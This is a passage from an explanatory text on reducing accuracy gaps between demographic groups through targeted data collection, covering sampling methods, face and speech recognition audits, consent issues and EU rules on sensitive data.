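With λ = 0, step 3 chooses 615 records from A and 495 from B, because at that point another dollar lowers either group's error by the same amount. With λ = 1, it spends the whole budget on B. While B's error is above 15%, the penalty makes lowering B's error by one point worth the same as lowering A's by 7.7 points. Every purchase lowers the error over all patients, but the purchase that lowers it most also widens the gap between the groups. Slice Tuner would not choose that purchase, because its sum gives each group equal weight, whatever the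 group's share of patients.

Tae and Whang compared the system with collecting the same number of records from every slice. The table gives results for datasets whose slices all started at the same size. Loss is log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most. The gap is the average difference between a slice's loss and the overall loss.

| Dataset and budget | Loss: before / equal purchase / Slice Tuner | Gap: before / equal purchase / Slice Tuner |
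|---|---|---|
| Pictures of clothing, 3,000 | 0.472 / 0.355 / 0.341 | 0.283 / 0.230 / 0.173 |
| Clothing and handwritten digits, 3,000 | 0.301 / 0.240 / 0.235 | 0.207 / 0.182 / 0.147 |
| Faces, by race and sex, 3,000 | 0.562 / 0.554 / 0.547 | 0.091 / 0.081 / 0.071 |
| Adult census incomes, by race and sex, 300 | 0.263 / 0.257 / 0.253 | 0.103 / 0.099 / 0.094 |

Slice Tuner reduced both loss and gap on every dataset, but its advantage over collecting equal amounts of data for each slice was much smaller on data about people than on clothing data. On the face data, the two methods' margins of error for the gap overlap. On the census data, raising λ from 0 to 10 left the gap at 0.104, as one would expect if most of the gap is noise. Each slice had 500 test records, so the overall loss weights slices equally and does not measure accuracy for the whole population.

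On the mixture of clothing and digits, spending the whole budget based on the first curves raised the largest gap for any slice from 0.69 to 1.17, while refitting the curves between purchases cut it to between 0.40 and 0.49.

### When records cost more for some groups

A developer who buys data in small steps does not need to estimate whole learning curves. In *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022) spend a small fixed sum at each step. They estimate how much the model would improve if they spent that sum on each group, then buy from the group with the largest estimated improvement. The developer sets a weight for each group's performance, so improvements for a neglected group can count for more. Cai and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best split if returns diminish and each group's records affect only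 that group's performance. In simulations, it also worked when one group's records improved performance for other groups.

Their example is a model that detects deforestation in satellite images of four countries. The budget is 1,000, and a labelled image costs 2 in country 3 and 1 elsewhere. For every country except country 2, an image from another country is worth 30% as much as a local one. In country 2, local images are worth half as much as local images elsewhere. The table shows performance on an arbitrary scale, where higher is better.

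| Buying rule | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Always buy for the worst-served country | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

The rule with the highest average buys 500 images each from countries 1 and 4 and none from the others. Country 2 still does slightly better than with equal numbers because of the extra images from elsewhere, but country 3 does worse because its images are expensive. The gap between the best- and worst-served countries grows from 2.8 to 8.2. Groups that are hard to recruit often have few records already, so a rule based only on improvement per dollar can keep passing them over unless the developer gives them extra weight.

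### Always sampling from the worst-off group

Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, propose a rule that needs neither curves nor prices:

1. Measure the current model's loss for each group on a fixed comparison set.
2. Draw a labelled record from the group with the highest loss.
3. Adjust the model slightly to fit that record, and repeat.

For methods such as linear and logistic regression, the average of the models from all rounds provably approaches the model with the lowest possible loss on its worst-served group. This goal, called min-max fairness, does not require equal errors across groups, so it gives no reason to make a well-served group worse off unless that helps the worst-served one.

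A group can look well served only because the developer has few records to check it on. To guard against this, Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, add a margin to each group's measured loss and draw the next pair of records from the group with the highest total, using one record for training and one for checking. The margin shrinks as the group's records accumulate. If any group has too few records, the next pair comes from that group instead. In a synthetic test, a rule without these safeguards often settled on the wrong mix of groups.

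In tests, Abernethy and colleagues predicted cannabis use for people from different countries, and crime rates for communities grouped by majority race. In both cases the worst-off group's loss fell, while other groups' losses typically rose. When the task was to predict readmission from 101,766 hospital records, the two oldest age groups had lower error under the rule than under ordinary training.

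Shekhar and colleagues predicted sex from photographs of faces. Accuracy was lowest for Asian people, who made up only 14% of the images, and adaptive sampling gave clearly higher worst-group accuracy than sampling equal numbers from each group or keeping the natural mix. On the Adult data, it beat equal sampling only while the training set was small. With more records, every method approached a worst-group accuracy of about 80.5%, roughly the best logistic regression can do for white men even when trained on them alone.

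Because of that ceiling, White men remain the worst-off group however many of their records the developer adds, so the rule keeps choosing them even though other groups could still improve. Suppose a hospital trains a separate model for each of two equally large groups. With n training records, the error is 25% + 1,000/n percentage points for group A, whose outcomes are very noisy, and 5% + 5,000/n percentage points for group B. Each group has 500 records, and the hospital can afford 1,000 more in total.

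| How the hospital chooses the new records | Error, A | Error, B | Gap (points) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new records | 27.0% | 15.0% | 12.0 | 21.0% |
| Always from the worst-off group | 25.7% | 15.0% | 10.7 | 20.3% |
| Half of the draws from the whole population | 25.8% | 11.7% | 14.1 | 18.7% |
| Largest improvement per record | 26.6% | 8.6% | 18.0 | 17.6% |

The worst-group rule never draws from group B, because group A's error cannot fall below 25%. It achieves the smallest gap, but partly by leaving group B with errors that more data would remove.

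Abernethy and colleagues suggest the remedy in the third row of figures. With some probability p, here one half, the developer draws the next record from the whole population instead of the worst-off group. In the example, group A loses 0.1 points as a result and group B gains 3.3.

Shekhar and colleagues instead track whether each group's accuracy is rising as its records accumulate, and prioritize groups that are still improving. They tested this on artificial data in which one group's accuracy soon levelled off at a low value while the other's kept improving with more records. Worst-group accuracy was about the same with and without this prioritization, but the other group's accuracy was 4 points higher with it.

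The procedures of Tae and Whang and of Cai and colleagues have a similar safeguard because they consider how fast a group's error is falling as well as how high it is. Cai and colleagues show the difference in a simulation of genetic risk scores, which estimate a person's risk of disease from their DNA. They simulated a disease for which the score worked better for people of African descent than for people of European descent, the reverse of the usual pattern. Going from 500 to 5,000 training pairs, each a patient and a healthy person, raised the score's value per person by 0.62 for people of African descent and 0.29 for people of European descent. The worst-group rule nevertheless collected only European records. When Cai and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the US population, their own procedure collected more African records than a representative sample would contain, and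 overall value was higher.

### Choosing individual records

A developer can also choose which person to label next within a pool of candidates. Bayesian experimental design does this by estimating how much each possible observation would reduce uncertainty. Hedman, Alger and colleagues (2026), in *FairBED*, subtract a fairness penalty from that estimate:

score = expected information about the outcome − β × penalty.

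They offer three penalties. The first measures how much can be learned from the data about a direct link between group and outcome, beyond what a person's other variables explain. The second measures how well someone could guess a person's group from the data, and the third is the sum of the first two. Collecting nothing scores zero, so a developer can stop when no candidate scores higher.

In their tests, they started with four labelled records and acquired labels one at a time, up to 400 (200 on a synthetic dataset), learning each person's group only when they acquired the label. The table shows two of the three tasks and the penalty on the direct link. The "group effect" is the average change in the predicted probability when only the person's recorded sex or gender changes.

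| Method | Census income: accuracy | Group effect | Student graduation: accuracy | Group effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 82.9% | 0.059 | 81.9% | 0.029 |
| Most uncertain cases | 84.1% | 0.086 | 82.7% | 0.032 |
| FairBED, β = 1 | 80.1% | 0.042 | 79.8% | 0.019 |
| FairBED, β = 10 | 74.1% | 0.033 | 71.7% | 0.014 |

Hedman and colleagues find that, at the same accuracy, the group effect is up to 26% lower with FairBED than with random data on the census task and 33% lower on the graduation task. But random data reach that accuracy with fewer labels. With 400 labels, FairBED is 2 to 3 points less accurate than random data when β = 1 and about 9 to 10 points less accurate when β = 10.

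The FairBED results do not include group gaps in error, and a smaller group effect need not narrow those gaps. If an outcome depends on group membership, data that hide that dependence can make predictions worse for one or both groups, as in the earlier example of ability tests. FairBED therefore suits a developer who wants predictions that do not depend on group membership, but its tests do not show that it makes errors more equal across groups.

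### What simulated collection leaves untested

In most of these tests, the researchers simulated data collection by hiding part of an existing dataset, or generating artificial records, and letting the procedure draw from them. In their two smaller tests, Abernethy and colleagues even used the same records to train the model, pick the worst-off group and report the results.

In simulations, a request for more data always succeeds at a known price and returns a record from the right population with a label as reliable as the rest. When a hospital asks a particular group for more data, many people may decline, those who agree may be unusually healthy, or each further recruit may cost more than the last. These problems could be worst for the groups the procedures are meant to help.

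Tae and Whang's face experiment is the exception. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 4 cents for each photograph they found online of a person of a requested race and sex. The team had to remove duplicates and photographs of the wrong demographic. Workers took an average of 105 seconds to find a photograph of an Indian woman and 68 seconds to find one of a Black man, so Slice Tuner treated the first as 50% more costly when it divided the budget, although the pay was the same. Even this experiment covers only images that were already online.

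A price per record also leaves out the harm that collection can do to the people in the data. Rolf and colleagues note that targeting a group can expose it to surveillance or bypass its consent. Cai and colleagues advise against expanding some datasets, such as records of people's contact with the police. The procedures mostly choose among groups, so they do not solve the problem of choosing among hospitals, where simple rules based on group membership failed.

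### Records gathered in use

The easiest new records to collect come from using the model, but they are not a representative sample. A lender learns whether someone repays only after approving the loan, and an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. This is called selective feedback, or the selective labels problem.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 800 in each group would repay.

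| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and repay | 650 | 370 |
| Approved, and default | 50 | 30 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 150 | 430 |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 150 | 170 |

The lender sees only the first two rows of figures. Default rates among approved borrowers are 7.1% and 7.5%, so the model looks equally good for both groups. But it refuses 19% of the good borrowers in group A and 54% of those in group B. If the model then trains on the new loans, it learns most about the kinds of people it already approves and little about the good borrowers it turned away, so another year of lending adds records without correcting the mistake.

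Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, argue that a lender should treat whether refused applicants would have repaid as uncertain, instead of assuming that they would have defaulted. The lender can approve clearly good applicants, refuse clearly bad ones, and use part of its budget to approve some in between and learn whether they repay. They simulated ten quarters of lending to artificial applicants, because real data don't include whether refused applicants would have repaid. The simulated lender chose its exploratory loans either at random, by favouring applicants more likely to repay, or only from applicants whose margin of error included the approval threshold.

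When the simulated repayment records were biased, these three lenders and one that never explored had very similar results. The lender that did better on fairness, at little or no cost in profit, trained its model on observed profits plus the model's own estimates for refused loans. But as printed, the training formula credits the lender with the expected profit on loans it refuses, whereas the paper's earlier definition counts refusing a good borrower as a loss. That formula lets the model improve its score by predicting higher repayment for refused applicants, whether or not they would repay. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that exploration, or better accounting for refused loans, narrows gaps.

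*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows analytically that naive ways of handling the missing outcomes do not guarantee fairness. It proposes a second model to predict those outcomes, and uses that model's confidence to bound how far fairness measured with predicted outcomes can be from its true value. In partly simulated environments, the resulting lending policy was about as fair and as successful as one with access to every outcome. The approach still depends on how reliable the second model's confidence estimates are for people whom the lender has rarely approved.

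Approving some applicants at random would produce a fairer sample, but two people with the same file could get different decisions, which Lee and colleagues warn may breach European non-discrimination law. The benefits can also take a long time to appear. They cite an earlier experiment in which policies with random approvals overtook a fixed rule only after 50 rounds, which would take more than 12 years for a lender that updates its model every quarter.

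## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies that sell face analysis software gathered new data after outside auditors published the software's error rates, and the auditors then tested the new versions. The audits measured real products before and after the change, unlike the hospital experiments, the property tax simulations and most tests of collection procedures.

### Face analysis before and after an audit

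In the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). In some test sets of the time, only 5.4% of the people had darker skin and only 22.5% were women, so a program could fail on darker-skinned women and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more even benchmark from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. About a fifth were darker-skinned women.

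They sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018. That August, Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on new versions of the companies' systems and added two companies. The table shows error rates in May 2017 and August 2018.

| Company | Overall error | Error, darker-skinned women | Gap with lighter-skinned men (points) |
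|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% → 0.5% | 20.8% → 1.5% | 20.8 → 1.5 |
| Face++ | 9.9% → 1.6% | 34.5% → 4.1% | 33.7 → 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1% → 4.4% | 34.7% → 17.0% | 34.4 → 16.7 |
| Amazon (2018 only) | 8.7% | 31.4% | 31.4 |
| Kairos (2018 only) | 6.6% | 22.5% | 22.5 |

The gap narrowed almost entirely because predictions for darker-skinned women improved. The error for lighter-skinned men was already below 1% and fell by at most 0.3 points, so none of the narrowing came from levelling down. Darker-skinned women accounted for about 4.4 of Microsoft's 6.2 points of overall error in 2017, which is why the overall figure improved so much. If they had made up only 1% of the benchmark, the same improvement for them would have lowered the overall error by about 0.2 points, and a company that tracked only overall error might not have made it.

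The re-audit also suggests that little of the original error for darker-skinned women was noise. Both tests used the same portraits, so any noise from cameras capturing darker skin poorly, one explanation for the original gap, would have remained in the second test. Microsoft's error rate for these women in the re-audit was 1.5%, so the noise can be no higher than about that, though the figure rests on about four mistakes. Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* reports that Buolamwini also concluded that physics was not the core of the problem.

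Face analysis is therefore the favourable case that Ding and colleagues contrasted with predicting income.

### How much of the improvement came from data

The companies gave data much of the credit. IBM wrote that "AI systems are only as effective as the data they're trained on", and Microsoft and Kairos published similar statements. Microsoft said it had expanded its training and test data, begun collecting new data focused on skin tone, gender and age, and improved its classifier. IBM's new service also used different training data and different recognition capabilities. Buolamwini and Raji could not see what was in the new datasets or how the training had changed.

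Only the companies could separate the two effects, and each would have to train its old model on the new data and its new model on the old data. Even then, the measured effect of the data might depend on which change is counted first. Suppose the error for darker-skinned women is 35% with the old model and old data, 15% with the old model and new data, 12% with the new model and old data, and 4% with both new. The new data then accounts for 20 of the 31 points if the data changes first, but only 8 if the model changes first.

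Several other features of the re-audit limit what it can show:

- Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so there is no way to tell how much products improved without an audit. Buolamwini and Raji say that naming companies made the difference, but the two unnamed ones may have been improving just as fast.
- IBM released its new version 66 days after the auditors contacted it, so some of the work had probably begun earlier.
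- The auditors had not released the benchmark, but their paper explained how to rebuild it. A company could have tuned its product to these particular faces.

A system's measured error can depend heavily on how it is tested. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the benchmark, counting only predictions made with at least 99% confidence. The re-audit found 16.97%. As with Cooper and colleagues' voting systems, leaving out the hard cases made the error look smaller.

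### The gaps that remain in face recognition

Labelling a face as male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is. Phones and passport gates do one-to-one recognition, in which software computes how similar two photographs are and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. A false match occurs when the software accepts two different people as the same person, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects someone who is who they claim to be.

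NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019, and most of them performed differently for different groups. In one-to-one tests, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The quick fixes to gender classifiers had not carried over to face recognition.

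The latest figures, from Grother's presentation *Face Recognition* (June 2026), show that the false match rate still depends on demographic group for most algorithms submitted to NIST's continuing tests. For example, with one threshold for everybody, a March 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The last rate is over 200 times the first, although they differ by only 1.4 percentage points.

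NIST's web page on these tests, *FRTE Demographics*, gives different causes for false matches and false non-matches. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, because some faces resemble each other and the algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of different people from one group. A shortage of that group's faces in the training data can cause this. False non-matches depend strongly on image quality, which suffers when a camera underexposes dark skin or points too high for a short traveller. More training photographs might reduce false matches, but better lighting or an adjustable camera may do more to reduce false non-matches.

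There is some indirect evidence that training data matter. In 2019, NIST found that algorithms developed in Asia did not show the same dramatic difference between Asian and white faces in one-to-one tests, and suggested more diverse training data as a possible reason. Grother likewise notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. But NIST tests finished programs without seeing their training data, and developers in different countries differ in other ways.

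Errors also come from the time between photographs. When a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI compared photographs of young teenagers with ones taken ten years later, it failed to match 15.5% of the girls and 22.3% of the boys. Accuracy was best for people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60. A newer reference photograph would help regardless of the training data. Grother also reports that some algorithms do much better on the same task, so some of these errors are avoidable even with the existing photographs.

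### When a false match becomes a false alarm

Police and shops often search for a face in a gallery of many people. If a person is not in the gallery, each comparison is a fresh chance of a false match. With N people in the gallery and a false match rate of f, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)^N,

which is about N × f when that product is small.

Grother's example has a gallery of 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the smaller group and 1 in 10 million within the larger, and nobody matches across groups. The software searches the gallery for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in it.

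| | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| People in the gallery | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| False match rate | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 |
| Chance of a false alarm per search | 20% | 0.8% |
| False alarms in 1,000 searches | 200 | 8 |

The exact formula gives 18% instead of 20%. Better training data could lower the false match rate. A higher threshold could too, but it would cause more missed matches. The operator could also reduce false alarms by enrolling fewer people from the smaller group or searching for them less often. A gap in false alarms therefore depends on who is in the gallery and whom the operator searches for, and the model's developer usually controls neither.

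### Speech recognition

The best-known audit of speech recognition is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues. They ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in a human transcript. The rate averaged 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.

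The gap persisted when Koenecke and colleagues compared short phrases with identical wording. This suggests that it came mainly from the systems' difficulty with the sounds of Black speakers' English, not from unfamiliar grammar or vocabulary. They recommended training on more varied speech, including African American Vernacular English. This is reasonable, but they tested each system only once, so the audit cannot show whether adding such recordings narrows the gap. The companies have since replaced those systems, so the 2020 figures may not describe today's products.

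Speech recognition is another case where the test itself can create a gap. *Who Decides if AI is Fair?* (2021) examined software used on urban and rural speakers in India. The software appeared to perform differently for the two groups until more careful and expensive work on the human transcripts removed the difference.

Suppose the software gets 15% of words wrong in both groups, but the human transcribers get 2% wrong in one group and 10% in the other. If the mistakes fall on different words, the measured error is 17% for one group and 25% for the other. The gap comes entirely from the transcribers' mistakes, so a company that bought more recordings from the second group to close it would be solving the wrong problem. Checking a few hundred test transcripts first would be much cheaper.

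### What collection costs the people in the data

The groups a model serves worst are often those with the least power to refuse to give their data. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built the Diversity in Faces dataset to address the weaknesses the audit had found. The images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where users had posted them under licences that allow reuse. Those users could not have known that they were agreeing to face recognition research, and the people in the pictures had often not agreed to anything.

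In October 2019, the *New York Daily News* reported a more troubling case, in which contractors collecting face scans for Google offered people $5 gift cards. Workers told the newspaper that managers had sent them to find people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta. Some said they had been told to hurry people through the consent form or to hide that they were recording. Google said that it wanted the face unlock feature on its new phone to work for all skin tones, and it suspended the programme. Collecting more data from an under-represented group was statistically sound, but the contractors' methods put the burden on people for whom $5 was hard to turn down.

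There is still a serious case for collecting the data. People in badly served groups are already harmed by the errors, sometimes severely. Grother's presentation includes the cases of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police wrongly arrested after face recognition searches. It also includes the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Refusing to collect data leaves such errors uncorrected, and the re-audit shows that some very large gaps can close within months. Finding a gap also requires some data on the group concerned.

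Opponents reply that accuracy benefits whoever operates the system. Someone the police repeatedly search for may be better off if the software works badly on faces like theirs. People also cannot change their faces if their face data leaks, as they could change a password, and data gathered for one purpose tends to be used for others.

Better data might not have prevented the arrests either. In investigations, police often set the software to return a fixed number of candidates, whatever their scores. If the suspect is not in the gallery, every name on the list is wrong, so Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in this mode at 100%. Preventing an arrest then depends on the officers who review the list, and people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces.

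The disagreement depends largely on what the product is for. A phone owner wants the phone to recognise them, can refuse to take part in data collection, and gains if the product improves. Little of this is true of a person walking past a surveillance camera. The companies also came to treat the uses differently. After the protests over racial justice in June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a national law. IBM and Microsoft did this after the accuracy gaps between groups in their products had narrowed, so accuracy was not the only objection.

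Where collection is justified, a developer can still limit how many people it recruits. Alloula and colleagues propose a pilot test that can show whether a group's own records would help before anyone recruits thousands of its members. Measuring a model's error rate also often requires fewer people than training the model. If the true error rate is 1.5%, testing about 570 people estimates it to within one percentage point.

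Testing also raises a consent problem. NIST can measure differences between small groups because it holds millions of police mugshots and border photographs of people who had little choice about being photographed.

### European law on sensitive data

To close a gap between ethnic groups, a developer usually needs to know who belongs to which group. European data protection law forbids organisations to process special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, health and political opinions, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so balancing a dataset by sex raises fewer legal problems than balancing it by race.

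The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for finding and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop AI for uses such as hiring or credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, has widened the exception, replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

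Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
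- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The same article now covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the developers and users of other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Union gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits. Bias in such a tool can keep some groups from getting a service. The article does not require these organisations to look for bias, so one that prefers not to know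 about its gaps can leave them unmeasured.

In January 2026, before the regulation passed, the EU's data protection bodies recommended in a joint opinion that processing under the exception stay strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" test.

Under these conditions, a hospital that wants more records from an ethnic minority would first have to explain why synthetic records are not enough. It could cite the uneven results for small groups in Moroianu and colleagues' tests. The ban on sharing seems to rule out pooling ethnicity data with other hospitals under this exception, although another legal ground might allow it. The ban may also stop a company from giving the data to an outside auditor. A company that deletes the data after correcting the bias will have to collect them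 again to check next year's model.

The exception rests on public interest, so a company that uses it does not need each person's explicit consent. Other data protection duties still apply, such as telling people how it uses their data. Article 5 of the AI Act also prohibits systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV. Within those limits, organisations can largely decide for themselves whether to ask people before using their data.
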